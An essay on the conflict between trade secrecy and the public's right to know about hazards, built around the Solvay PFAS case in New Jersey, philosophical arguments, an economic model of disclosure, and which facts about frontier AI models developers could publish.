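# Trade secrecy and the public's right to know about technological hazards

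## What trade secrets and right-to-know laws protect

A trade secret is information that a business keeps from its rivals because they would profit from having it. Right-to-know laws require companies or public authorities to tell people about hazards they are exposed to. The two usually don't conflict, since people living near a bottling plant don't need the drink's recipe and rivals learn little from a warning label. They conflict when the same fact is useful both to rivals and to the people exposed, as the name of an industrial chemical can be.

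In West Deptford, New Jersey, Solvay Specialty Polymers, part of a Belgian chemical company, runs a plant that makes specialty plastics. Until 2010 the plant used PFNA, one of the PFAS or "forever chemicals", which do not break down and which build up in human blood. PFNA got into the local drinking water. Solvay phased it out in favour of other PFAS compounds, and would not say publicly what they were. The neighbours wanted the names. So, presumably, would any other maker of the same plastics that needed a substitute of its own. (Press coverage identifies no particular competitor who was after the formula, but a claim of trade secrecy makes little sense without one.)

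The Intercept (2020) reported in June that chemists from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state's environmental department had collected soil near the factory, analysed the molecules in it and inferred what the plant was probably using. The state sued Solvay that November. According to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2020), Solvay had claimed confidentiality for emissions information, safety data sheets and toxicology studies as well as the chemical's name. The state explains in a footnote that these claims prevent it from setting out certain facts in the complaint.

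Solvay agreed within weeks to release the studies, The Intercept (2020) reported. The agreement followed the lawsuit, records requests from several news organisations, and a reminder from the outlet that federal law does not let companies claim such studies as confidential. The studies described liver damage in rats and estimated that the human body takes two and a half to three years to clear half of the compounds.

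### Three conditions

American federal law, in the U.S. Code (2021), and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) define a trade secret in nearly the same way. Both require that the information is in fact secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The similarity is partly explained by a World Trade Organization treaty on intellectual property, the TRIPS Agreement. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the European wording follows Article 39.2 of that treaty.

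Whether information counts as secret depends on what people in the relevant trade know. The European test is whether it is generally known or readily accessible "within the circles that normally deal with the kind of information in question". A formula unknown to every resident of a town can therefore fail the test because every chemist in the industry knows it, while a particular combination of well-known ingredients can pass. *Trade Secret—Defined*, the Ninth Circuit's suggested jury instruction, gives a further American rule that information fails if a competitor could readily find it out by proper means. It is arguable whether the West Deptford compounds would have failed on that ground. Identifying them took slow and expensive laboratory work, which hardly counts as "readily", but a rival with a good laboratory could have dug up the same soil.

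A holder can also lose secrecy permanently. No court order could have made the toxicology studies secret again once they were out, and a Solvay spokesperson told The Intercept that the released information was "no longer trade secret and proprietary".

A trade secret's commercial value has to come from its secrecy, and the Ninth Circuit's wording refers to another person who could profit from its disclosure or use. A working substitute for PFNA plausibly meets that requirement, but the rat studies are a harder case. A competitor considering the same compound might save some money by reading them, but the larger cost of publication to the company would come from regulators, customers and people with contaminated wells. It is doubtful that the value of withholding the studies from those groups is the kind of commercial value the requirement covers.

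Companies usually show that they took reasonable measures to protect a secret by citing security precautions and confidentiality agreements. Giving information to a regulator does not necessarily end its confidentiality. WHYY's *South Jersey company confirms use of unregulated replacement for toxic chemical* quotes Solvay's statement to reporters that it had given its toxicology data to both agencies "with appropriate confidentiality designations".

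None of the three conditions concerns danger, so a fact about a poison qualifies as a trade secret on the same terms as a fact about a sauce.

Many kinds of business information can qualify as trade secrets. The 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, gives examples ranging from a formula for a chemical compound to a list of customers. Its definition, which ACC, an association of company lawyers, reproduces in its training material, required the business to be using the secret continuously. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute for the American states, dropped that requirement. The law firm Banner Witcoff explains that the newer definition protects secrets the owner has not yet been able to use, as well as negative knowledge, such as the results of long and costly research proving that a process does not work. The European Union extends the idea to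 business plans and market research in the recitals to its directive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, a page of guidance for prosecutors, calls the federal definition "very broad".

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Julius Hattingh (2025), a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, lists model architecture, training data, research ideas and knowledge of failed approaches among the things that could qualify as trade secrets in artificial intelligence. He adds that the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could also qualify, provided the developer treats it as a trade secret and would lose a competitive edge if it were disclosed. An outsider trying to judge the risk from a new system would want much of the same information, including what the system can do and what its developers tried without success.

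### Patents and confidential business information

Inventors typically must choose between keeping an invention secret, patenting it, and letting it pass into the public domain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy*. A patent holder publishes the invention and in return gets the right, for a limited term, to stop others from using it, even those who work it out by taking the product apart. Meade contrasts this with trade secrecy, which publication would destroy. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and gets a narrower right against people who steal the secret or break a confidence. Someone who buys an unpatented product and copies it has done nothing wrong under the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act*.

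Patent law requires disclosure. Trade secret law does not, but it does not forbid disclosure to the public either. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) recounts how American negotiators tried and failed to have TRIPS recognise trade secrets as property. The treaty refers instead to "undisclosed information" and requires member states to provide remedies against dishonest commercial practices. European law has largely kept to that view, while American law has moved towards treating trade secrets as property, which has constitutional consequences when a state forces publication. As Margoni and King (2026) note, the EU directive explicitly recognises disclosure as lawful where it is "required or allowed by Union law". A company that proves it has a trade secret has therefore proved that a rival may not steal it, but a different statute has to settle whether the company must publish it.

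Confidential business information (CBI) is commercial information that a company submits to a regulator and that the regulator must withhold from the public. It is broader than trade secrecy because a document can be commercially sensitive without meeting all three conditions above. A CBI claim can also block public access to a document on the day the company makes it, whereas trade secret status often stays unsettled until somebody litigates it. When The Intercept (2020) asked New Jersey for the Solvay studies in mid-June, a spokesperson took two weeks to confirm that the state had them and declined to release them because the company had submitted them as CBI. State law allowed the department to challenge the claim, but the department would not say whether it had.

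### The right to know

A right to know is the moral or legal claim of people exposed to a hazard to be told about it. The Delaware Riverkeeper Network, a local environmental group, made the moral claim in West Deptford when it told the state, in a letter quoted by WHYY, that people were entitled to learn what was in their air and drinking water and how the replacement compound could affect their health. Those who bear the risk have the strongest claim. Around the plant, they included residents with private wells and Solvay's workers, whose blood the company had been monitoring since 2011.

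Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, defend a broader public right to know about AI systems on democratic and economic grounds. They argue that the right matters even for people who lack the expertise to follow the technical detail. On this view, citizens can hold the right because they have a say in how the technology is governed, even if they haven't been exposed to a particular hazard. This broader right covers more people, but it gives less guidance about which facts they are owed than a right based on exposure, where someone who drinks from a contaminated well can say exactly what she needs to know.

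A right to know also requires someone with a duty to disclose. The Riverkeeper group sent its letters to the state's environmental commissioner, and The Intercept filed its request under New Jersey's open records law. Both asked for copies of records the government held. That kind of right covers only the government's files, and a CBI claim can block it. The chemical right-to-know statutes that followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, instead require companies themselves to disclose information.

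A duty to publish is much more demanding than a duty not to lie. A company that may not lie can still stay silent, or say something true but unhelpful. When Solvay was asked about the compounds in the soil, for example, it said that there was "no confirmed chemical identity" between them and the substances it used. That may well have been accurate. Confirmation required an analytical standard, a reference sample against which a laboratory can match what it finds, and according to the state, Solvay had not provided a publicly available one. Many legal systems treat a misleading half-truth as a form of deception, but this restricts only companies that choose to speak. A duty to publish removes the option of silence by fixing what the company must say, to whom and when. Only this duty seriously threatens trade secrets, because a company can keep a secret for decades without lying.

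Even then the threat is partial. LawAI, a research institute on law and artificial intelligence, observes that what a company wants to hide and what the public wants to know overlap only sometimes. In West Deptford, Solvay wanted to hide the compound's name and the neighbours wanted to know it. The compound's half-life in human blood mattered far more to the neighbours than to any rival, while few people other than rivals would have cared how Solvay used it to make plastics.

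### Who is told, and why others are not

"Disclosure" can mean telling the public, telling a regulator, or telling an outside expert who has agreed to keep the information confidential. People arguing about secrecy often misunderstand each other because they have different recipients in mind. Solvay, for example, could truthfully say that it had disclosed its toxicology data even though nobody had told the residents anything.

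Telling only a regulator about a hazard preserves the secret, but it protects people only to the extent that the regulator acts, and the record on that is discouraging. Solvay reported toxic effects in rats to the EPA in February 2011, more than nine years before the public could read about them. An earlier case involved GenX, a PFAS compound that DuPont made in North Carolina. The Intercept reported that DuPont had sent the EPA summaries of animal experiments showing serious harm, and that the agency filed them away and allowed the chemical's use. About 250,000 people were later found to have been drinking water that contained GenX and related compounds. These cases show that a regulator's knowledge is a poor substitute for the public's when outsiders cannot tell what the regulator knows, although two cases are not enough to show that regulators usually fail.

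The expert bound to confidentiality might be a doctor treating an exposed worker, an auditor, or a scientist checking the company's results. West Deptford had no such arrangement, which hurt independent researchers. Jamie DeWitt, a toxicologist at East Carolina University, told The Intercept that without the industry's tests she wasted money, students' time and animals' lives finding out which concentrations were toxic. A confidential copy of the tests would have solved her problem, but it would have done less for a family deciding whether to drink the tap water, unless she were free to tell them her conclusions.

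Some scholars who agree that the public is owed more information disagree about who should receive it. Hattingh wants a rule requiring developers to publish facts essential to understanding catastrophic risk, even if those facts are trade secrets. Keller and Aplin expect exceptions to trade secret law to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. They would rather rely on third parties who take part in the process and act as stewards of the public interest.

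Information may be withheld for several distinct reasons. The commercial reason, discussed so far, is that disclosure would benefit a rival. The security reason is that disclosure could help an attacker, a danger that would be just as great if the company had no competitors. Personal privacy protects individuals who appear in the records. It would have justified removing the names of Solvay's workers from the blood-monitoring results, but not withholding the half-life. Legal privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers. It covers counsel's advice about a toxicology study, but sending the study to counsel does not make its findings privileged.

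A company may have several of these reasons at once, and the one it relies on matters because money can compensate for a commercial loss but cannot undo an attack that publication made possible. Hattingh proposes a rule under which a developer could not withhold a fact essential to public understanding of catastrophic risk for commercial reasons, but could withhold it if publication would endanger public safety. If a redaction is marked only "confidential", readers cannot tell which reason they would need to dispute.

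### Five questions for any disclosure rule

Whatever the technology, a rule about disclosure has to settle five things.

1. What may the company withhold? A rule can sort information by category, so that a formula may stay secret and a health study may not, or it can weigh each item against the public's need for it.

2. Who proves that the information qualifies? *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* identifies the awkwardness here: it is hard to judge whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing it. If nobody has to prove anything, the company's own label decides the matter by default.

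3. Who sees it anyway? Regulators, doctors and outside evaluators can all receive what the public does not, on terms that say what they may do with it and whether they may report what they conclude.

4. For how long? A patent expires, but a trade secret lasts until somebody lets it out or works it out. When Solvay released its studies it also announced that it would stop using its current compounds at West Deptford in 2021, so the secrecy had lasted for nearly the whole working life of the product.

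5. With what compensation? If a trade secret is property, a state that destroys its value by publishing it may owe the owner something. Hattingh notes that a legislature can provide for payment, or can make disclosure the price of a benefit such as registration or a shield from liability. In West Deptford the large sums went the other way. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Proposed Solvay West Deptford Plant PFAS Settlement* puts the company's financial commitments at nearly $394 million, under an agreement that a court approved in March 2024. That money was for the pollution and its cleanup, and the state's summary of the terms lists no payment for the years in which residents could not read the studies.

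## Moral reasons for trade secrecy and where they stop

Answering these five questions requires some view of why a company may keep secrets at all. Philosophers usually defend intellectual property on one of three grounds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* lists as utilitarian (it encourages people to produce useful things), Lockean (it rewards their labour) and personality-based (it protects something tied to who they are). Trade secrecy has a further defence, based on fair dealing between competitors and colleagues, which has little to do with property.

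The best-known debate on the subject is between two philosophers, Edwin Hettinger, who attacked trade secrecy in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989), and Lynn Sharp Paine, who defended it two years later. They argued mainly about competitors and employees. A harder case is someone like the owner of a private well in West Deptford, who doesn't work in the plastics trade, has bought nothing from the plant and never agreed to drink its waste. A good reason to keep a formula from a competitor may not justify keeping anything from her.

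### The incentive to invest

The usual argument runs as follows.

1. Useful information is often expensive to produce and cheap to copy.
2. A company that expects rivals to copy its results will spend less on producing them.
3. Legal protection for secrets makes copying harder, so companies spend more.
4. Society gains more from the extra information than it loses by letting one company keep it.

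*Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* gives the example of a music streaming service that might spend millions of dollars on an algorithm that matches songs to listeners' moods. Patent and copyright law probably would not cover the algorithm, and an employee could take it to a competitor.

Hettinger argued that because one person's use of an idea leaves it intact for everyone else, those who would restrict its use must justify doing so. He thought only the need for incentives could justify restrictions, and he accepted that argument for intellectual property in general. He doubted that it could justify trade secrets because, unlike patents, they encourage people to keep their ideas unpublished for as long as they can. He suggested that lawmakers consider abolishing most kinds of trade secret and relying more on patents.

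Paine replied that rivals may lawfully take a product apart, so technical secrets tend to get out once the product is on sale. She also pointed out that businesses would keep customer lists and cost records whether or not the law rewarded them. Her second point damages the incentive argument, since the law protects those lists even though businesses need no incentive to keep them.

For the well owner, the problem is premise 4. A company can profit from secrecy by selling something that its rivals cannot make, or by continuing to sell something that customers, regulators or neighbours would object to if they understood it. Only the first kind of profit is evidence that the investment was useful to anyone else. Yet, as *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* points out, a firm values the secrecy of its data at least as much when they contain evidence of wrongdoing. PBS's *The Evidence*, a page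 accompanying an American television documentary, describes a case of the second kind, in which the chemical industry did not tell the public about consumer products that used vinyl chloride as an aerosol and withheld information about potential health effects. Rewarding that sort of secrecy encourages investment in products that people would refuse if they knew more.

The argument for secrecy is partly right. A company may lose its lead if the name of a chemical is published, and a rival that can read the company's safety study may skip doing its own. But the second problem can be remedied by making the rival pay a share of the study's cost, so it is a poor reason to withhold the results from people who are drinking the substance.

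### Desert for labour

The Lockean argument has three premises: people who work to discover something deserve a reward, the discovery would not exist without their work, and control over it is the fitting reward. Hettinger objected mainly to the third. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Lawrence Becker, who observed that parents work hard to raise children but do not deserve to own them as a result. Hettinger added that intellectual property does not reliably reward people in proportion to the value of their labour. Another problem is that every discoverer relies on earlier ones, who seem to deserve a share.

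The Acton Institute (2007), a free-market think tank, replied that a free market can in principle give all earlier contributors their due, if their due is whatever willing buyers and sellers would agree on.

That may answer Hettinger, but it weakens the company's position in West Deptford. The well owner bears part of the cost of the product and never agreed to any transaction. By the Acton Institute's own standard, nobody has given her what she is due. Even on a more generous idea of desert, the chemists who ran a toxicology study deserve their salaries and credit for their work, but it is hard to see how their effort could entitle their employer to the silence of everyone who knows the results.

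### Fair competition and kept confidences

Paine disagreed with Hettinger about what justifies trade secrecy. She thought it rests on ordinary morality between people who do business with each other, and that it would deserve protection even if it did nothing for innovation.

One of her arguments is that fair competition requires some limit on gaining an advantage by deceit and at a rival's expense. Suppose an entrepreneur has written a valuable program, and a competitor poses as a customer to learn how it works. The competitor can then undersell the entrepreneur because he did not pay to develop the program.

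Her other argument concerns confidences. People often need to share an idea before they can do anything with it, and they will share it only if they can trust the recipient. Paine imagines three entrepreneurs who show their cookie recipe to an investor, who then sells it to a multinational food company. Without a legal remedy, people in their position would deal only with relatives and friends, and companies would hire on the same basis. Some evidence suggests that this kind of trust matters at a larger scale. Schultz interviewed intellectual property lawyers and other experts inside leading biopharmaceutical companies for *Trade secrecy, knowledge sharing, and cooperation*. They described rivals sharing manufacturing know-how with each other during the Covid-19 pandemic under trade secret assurances. Lawyers who work with trade secrets are likely to favor them, but the transfers are a real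 benefit.

This account fits the law better than the incentive argument does. It explains why a company may not bribe a rival's employee but may take apart the rival's product, and why customer lists count as trade secrets. It is also older. In *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, Kapczynski argues that American law once treated secrecy as a matter of fair competition and commercial morality, and that lawyers later recast it as intellectual property. She finds that under the earlier view, the Supreme Court rejected trade secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know, even at the height of laissez-faire.

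The earlier judges seem to have been consistent. Fairness between competitors determines who may profit from a discovery, and the well owner is not trying to profit. If the company publishes what she needs, its rivals will read it too. That disadvantage is a reason to publish the hazard without the manufacturing process wherever the two can be separated, but she has cheated nobody by learning what is in her water. An employee who promises to keep a process secret owes that silence to the employer, but neither of them can use the promise to cancel a duty they owe to a third person.

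Paine herself accepted that sellers must tell buyers about hidden defects and risks to health and safety, but she treated this as a limited exception to a general right to remain silent. The exception looks too narrow. If a company owes a warning to buyers, who chose the product and can stop buying it, it can hardly owe less to people who are exposed to its risks without having a choice.

### The liberty not to speak

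Paine's argument for a right to remain silent begins with individuals. Paine holds that a person's ideas are part of who she is, and that forcing her to reveal them would invade her privacy and distort her thinking. So nobody has a general claim to hear them, and anyone who wants disclosure must justify it, which reverses the burden of proof in Hettinger's argument.

The philosopher Sissela Bok took a similar starting point in *Secrets*, her 1982 book on the ethics of concealment. Lee's collection *Bok* (2011) reproduces a passage in which she says that secrets, unlike lies, do not always need a justification. In another passage in the collection, she argues that people should be allowed to control their secrets because this control protects their identity, plans, actions and property. Without it, she writes, human beings "could not remain either sane or free".

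Bok devoted a chapter to trade and corporate secrecy, and some of her four reasons for secrecy fit companies better than others. A corporation has plans that others could frustrate and property they could take, but it has no sanity to protect. Her presumption in favour of secrecy covers individuals' personal matters, and gives them only partial control even over those. Paine also noticed the difficulty. She asked whether it matters whether a corporation has two members or 100,000 employees, and answered by returning to the importance of trust at work. For large companies, then, the argument from liberty mostly reduces to the argument from keeping confidences.

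The same reasons count for the well owner, who also has plans and a body to look after. The Kirkus review of Bok's *Secrets* (1982) quotes her observation that secret practices protect some people's liberty while impairing that of others. Bok defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information from reaching somebody, which is more than failing to volunteer it. If New Jersey is right that Solvay had made no reference sample publicly available for the compounds in the soil, the company was hindering other people's enquiries as well as failing to volunteer what it knew.

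In *None of Your Business Ethics*, Caulfield (2021) defends a wide moral privilege for firms to keep secrets. His main example is pay. Managers who must avoid discriminating between employees can often do so without publishing anyone's salary. He argues that when there are several ways to achieve a required end, managers may choose among them, so disclosure is optional in such cases.

The corresponding choice for a chemical company would be to clean the water instead of naming the contaminant. If the company cleaned all the water before anyone drank it, Caulfield's argument would succeed. But while some contamination remains, the well owner has to decide whether to drink the water, and someone who drank it for years has to decide what to ask her doctor. The company cannot make those decisions for them by quietly cleaning the water.

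### Reasons to tell the people exposed

The simplest reason for disclosure is to prevent harm to others. Someone who creates a danger ordinarily has a duty to warn the people it may reach, even if he was entitled to create it. A farmer may spray a field beside a footpath, but he ought to put up a sign.

A more ambitious argument appeals to consent. It holds that imposing a serious risk on someone wrongs her unless she agrees to it, and that she cannot agree without knowing roughly what the risk is, so a company that hides the risk from her wrongs her by imposing it. Agreement does require that knowledge, but the claim that imposing a serious risk always requires agreement is too strong. Motorists impose a risk of death on pedestrians every day without asking them, and a society that required everyone's consent would have no traffic and no factories. A weaker and more plausible premise is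 that people may impose risks without individual consent if they follow rules that those at risk could reasonably accept. It is hard to imagine the well owner accepting a rule that lets only the company know what is in her water.

Disclosure also lets people protect themselves. This is the most practical reason for it, and it sets a fairly precise standard for what a company should publish, which is whatever would help someone decide to install a filter, move a crib or see a doctor. The reason does not apply when people can do nothing to protect themselves, as when a person learns of an unavoidable exposure that ended twenty years ago and for which medicine offers no test or treatment. She might still use the knowledge to seek compensation or to decide how to vote.

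Keller and Aplin base their broader right to know partly on the democratic argument that voters cannot decide well about hazards only the company understands. *The Public History of Trade Secrets* draws from the old cases the legal principle that a state may require companies to disclose certain secrets as a condition of taking part in the market. The democratic argument supports less urgent disclosure than self-protection does, because a legislature can usually wait for a report, while a family with a contaminated well needs the information immediately.

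### Who, how likely, and whether a regulator is enough

These reasons are all less certain in borderline cases. It is often unclear who counts as exposed. Someone who drinks from a contaminated well plainly does, but a pollutant can travel far downstream, and a widely sold product can reach nearly everyone. People also may not know they are exposed until somebody tells them. A rule that limits disclosure to exposed people who ask will therefore miss many of those it is meant for, which is a good argument for publishing the information to everyone.

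Limits on trade secrecy need a threshold for how probable a harm must be, because almost any substance might injure somebody in some dose. In *When Trade Secrecy Goes Too Far*, Zink proposes bringing the precautionary principle into American trade secret law. That principle, which she credits to European law, allows governments to act against a serious possible harm before scientists have proved it. It works well against a company that refuses to release anything until the harm is certain. Without a threshold, however, it would require the release of nearly everything, and a warning about every conceivable danger doesn't help anyone choose between them.

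A fixed percentage threshold would not work much better, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion calls for different treatment than the same chance of a rash. A more promising test counts information as risk-relevant if it would change a reasonable outsider's estimate of how likely or severe a harm is, or of how well the company guards against it. Reassuring results can meet this test as easily as alarming ones. Its weakness is that the company usually applies it first, since only the company has seen the information.

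The company may offer to tell a regulator instead. If the regulator is competent, this can satisfy much of the democratic argument, because citizens routinely delegate technical decisions. It may even satisfy the weaker argument from consent. But *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* notes that courts and agencies often lack the resources to analyse what they hold, and the years that Solvay's rat data spent with the EPA suggest that long delays can result. Self-protection is also difficult to delegate. A regulator can set a limit for drinking water, but a pregnant woman may reasonably want a wider safety margin than the official one, and she needs the facts to choose it. Telling only the regulator is easiest to defend for details she could not use, such as the plant's reaction temperature.

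### Would companies test less?

The discussion so far has assumed that the company already has information to disclose. But someone must first pay for research such as a rat study, and a company that has to publish whatever it finds may prefer not to do the research. This is the best economic argument against forced disclosure, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010) develop it in a formal model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

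Each firm in the model sells a different product and does not know how harmful it is. It can find out by paying for a test, which costs some firms more than others, and it can prove the result to consumers. Firms pay nothing for the harm they cause. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish the result. Under voluntary disclosure, it publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Consumers become suspicious when a firm publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. A firm with a bad result therefore loses less by withholding it than by publishing it.

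Firms have more reason to test when disclosure is voluntary. A firm that gets a bad result can withhold it and pass for one that never tested, and a firm that does not test may be wrongly suspected of hiding a bad result.

One of Polinsky and Shavell's examples shows how the public might benefit. Ninety percent of consumers value a product at 5, and the rest value it at 7. The product costs nothing to make and does harm of either 4 or 6 to whoever buys it. Three products in four do harm of 6. A test costs half of the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

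Take mandatory disclosure first. Consumers expect an untested product to do harm of 5.5, so only those who value it at 7 will buy. The firm charges them 1.5 and earns 0.15 per consumer, counting everyone in the market. A firm that tests and finds harm of 4 can charge 1 and sell to everybody, which earns it 1. If it finds harm of 6 it must admit this, and it earns 0.1. Its expected earnings are

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325.

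Testing would raise a firm's earnings by 0.175, which is less than even the cheap test costs, so no firm tests. Social welfare, which is the product's value to its buyers minus the harm and all the costs, is 0.15.

Now let firms keep quiet, and suppose that those with cheap tests use them. Half of all firms are silent out of ignorance and another 37.5% are silent because they got bad news. Consumers facing a silent firm average over the two groups and expect harm of 5.71. Such a firm can charge 1.29 and earn 0.129. A firm that tests now expects

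0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.129 = 0.346,

so the test is worth about 0.218 to it. That exceeds 0.2, and the firms with cheap tests do use them. Welfare rises to 0.163, because some firms discover that their products are the better kind and people who value them at 5 can buy with confidence.

The result depends on the numbers. If only one product in five is the worse kind, firms with cheap tests use them under either rule. Allowing firms to withhold bad results then produces no extra knowledge and lets them sell a product that does harm of 6 to people who value it at 5. Welfare is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple general condition for when each rule is better.

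They do say that disclosure should be mandatory if the government could regulate testing perfectly. The table below uses their figures to show what a duty to test would achieve. They calculate the first two rows, and the last two follow from the same assumptions.

| Rule | Welfare if one product in five is the worse kind | Welfare if three in four are |
|---|---|---|
| Firms must publish any result | 0.79 | 0.15 |
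| Firms may keep quiet | 0.70 | 0.163 |
| Firms with cheap tests must test and publish | 0.79 | 0.163 |
| All firms must test and publish | 0.38 | −0.225 |

A duty to test removes the advantage of letting firms stay silent if it covers only the firms whose information is worth the cost of testing. It then matches the better of the two disclosure rules in both columns. A duty on every firm is wasteful in this example, because half of them spend 1 on information worth about 0.2 to society. Regulators rarely know which firms should test, and they know only some of the questions to ask. For example, Polinsky and Shavell mention that American rules require mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance for 30 minutes, but not to test whether the smoke is toxic.

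These sums leave out the well owner because only buyers can be hurt in the model. Adding her breaks the tie in the right-hand column. Suppose that neighbours who learn of a confirmed bad result can take a precaution worth 0.1, which they would not take on suspicion alone. Bad results turn up at 37.5% of firms, so publishing them adds 0.0375 and brings total welfare under the well-aimed duty to 0.20, while welfare under voluntary disclosure stays at 0.163. Publication is better as long as the precaution has any positive value.

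Applying the model to her raises a deeper problem. Under voluntary disclosure, firms test because good results attract customers. But customers who buy plastics have much less reason to care what the factory does to a neighbour's well, so a reassuring study of the groundwater will attract few of them. When good results don't increase sales, allowing a firm to hide bad ones gives it no reason to test, and the public gets nothing in return for the secrecy.

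Liability could give firms the motive to disclose that they otherwise lack. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules become equivalent if firms must pay for all the harm their products do to buyers, whether or not the firms were careless. If buyers can also take precautions, firms in their analysis even have a reason to publish bad results, because buyers who take care suffer less harm and the firm pays less. The same reasoning should extend to neighbours, but only if the injured can trace the harm to its source and sue. A book excerpted by Oxford University Press (2008) describes documents uncovered in litigation that prove companies knew of significant health hazards years or even decades before anyone acknowledged them. It adds that defendants in such cases will often pay a plaintiff more to settle if the documents stay secret, which leaves the next injured person to start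 without them.

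## Which facts about frontier AI models matter for both risk and competition

In West Deptford it was mostly clear who needed which fact. It is less clear with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It helps to ask whether a fact the developer knows would change a reasonable outsider's estimate of the risk, and whether it would help a rival. The public loses little when a company keeps secret a fact that helps only rivals, and the company has no commercial reason to hide one that matters only for risk. The hard cases are facts that matter for both, and there are fewer of them than the breadth of trade secret law suggests.

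### What a developer knows

Rivals would most like to know how a developer built its model. The weights are the billions of numbers that the model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the product. An ordinary reader would learn nothing about risk from them, but a specialist could use them to run and test the model. Hattingh notes that outsiders may sometimes need this "deep access" to judge how dangerous a model is. The architecture, or the arrangement of the network's parts, matters less for risk, unless a new design reasoned in a form people could not read, which would make the model harder to monitor.

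Training compute is the amount of calculation that went into the model. Legislators use it to decide which models count as frontier models, so a rough figure is relevant to risk, while the exact one is mainly useful to competitors. The data mixture is the recipe of web pages, books, code and other material in the training set. People worried about risk need only parts of the recipe, such as whether the developer removed papers on making pathogens, and whether test questions got into the training data and inflated the scores. (European law already requires a public summary of training data.)

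Dangerous-capability scores, safeguard failure rates and incident records are much more useful to the public than to rivals, who can't build anything from them. They show how well a model does at tasks such as breaking into computer networks, how often its protections let a dangerous request through, and what has gone wrong in use. Anthropic already publishes some of its incident records. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes the company's September 2026 report on misuse, which covers a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. One purpose of these reports is to help other AI developers stop similar threats, so Anthropic can hardly regard the cases as commercially valuable. But Anthropic selects the cases from threats it disrupted, so readers cannot tell how many it missed.

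The remaining facts concern test methods and internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model, often before release. Both matter for risk. Disclosing them can also help a rival, and how much it helps depends on the detail the developer gives.

### Where commercial value begins

The table describes three items at increasing levels of detail. The judgements about value to a rival are the author's own, and the figures are invented.

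| Item | Summary | Design | Full materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | The model completed 12 of 40 break-in exercises: little value | Number of attempts, tools allowed, safeguards on or off: usually little | Exercises, solutions and marking software: high |
| Safeguard failure rate | One dangerous request in 100 gets through: little value | Who tried to beat the filter, and how hard: little | The filter and the requests that beat it: high |
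| Internal deployment | An unreleased model is already at work in the company: high until release | Its permissions and who monitors it: little more | Logs of its work: high |

A rival that reads "12 of 40" learns that a success rate of 30% is possible, but not how to reach it. The figure is also hard for the public to interpret. Suppose the model has a 30% chance at each exercise on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. With five attempts its chance of completing an exercise is

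1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

The same model could score 30% or 83% depending on how many attempts the developer allowed. Outsiders need to know the number of attempts, and disclosing it would help rivals little. But the exercises cost money to write, and publishing them would spoil the test because later models could train on the answers.

Hattingh gives the example of a developer that invents a novel and highly efficient test whose basic premise is commercially valuable because a competitor could reconstruct the test from it. The developer might then redact the whole procedure. The conflict is real, but the commercial loss is unusual because the public benefits when a second company tests its models better. If the concern is the developer's lost investment, the competitor could pay a share of the cost, as companies do for chemical safety studies.

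Customers or regulators are probably most interested in how often a model's safeguards fail. The company may lose sales because of their reaction but, as with Solvay's rat studies, that hardly makes the failure rate a trade secret. The design of the test matters because a filter that stops 99 out of 100 crude requests may do much worse against a skilled attacker. Publishing the full test materials would help attackers as well as rivals, so there is also a security reason to withhold them.

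Internal deployment is an exception because competitors and the public have most to learn from different facts. Competitors who learn that a stronger model exists can tell how far behind they are, and they gain little more from knowing what it is allowed to do without human approval. That second fact matters more to the public, since a model with access to a company's systems could cause harm before anyone outside has heard of it. Keeping the model's existence secret also loses most of its value once the company releases the model.

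### What developers publish now

The fullest measure of current practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other American universities began in 2023. ("Foundation model" is a term for general-purpose models, including some well behind the frontier.) The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

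The average final score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, between 31 and 46. (The paper also gives lower scores for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, 43 and 28, but its overall average works only with 46 and 31.)

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the sharp fall since 2024 comes from changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and deliberately made several others harder to satisfy. It also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did worse. The better evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its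 training data, and OpenAI no longer named its compute provider, which it had identified as Microsoft Azure a year earlier.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. The next lowest categories were usage data, at 25%, and compute, at 26%. Competition could explain much of why companies disclose so little about data and compute, although Wan and colleagues also point to copyright lawsuits as a reason for withholding information about data.

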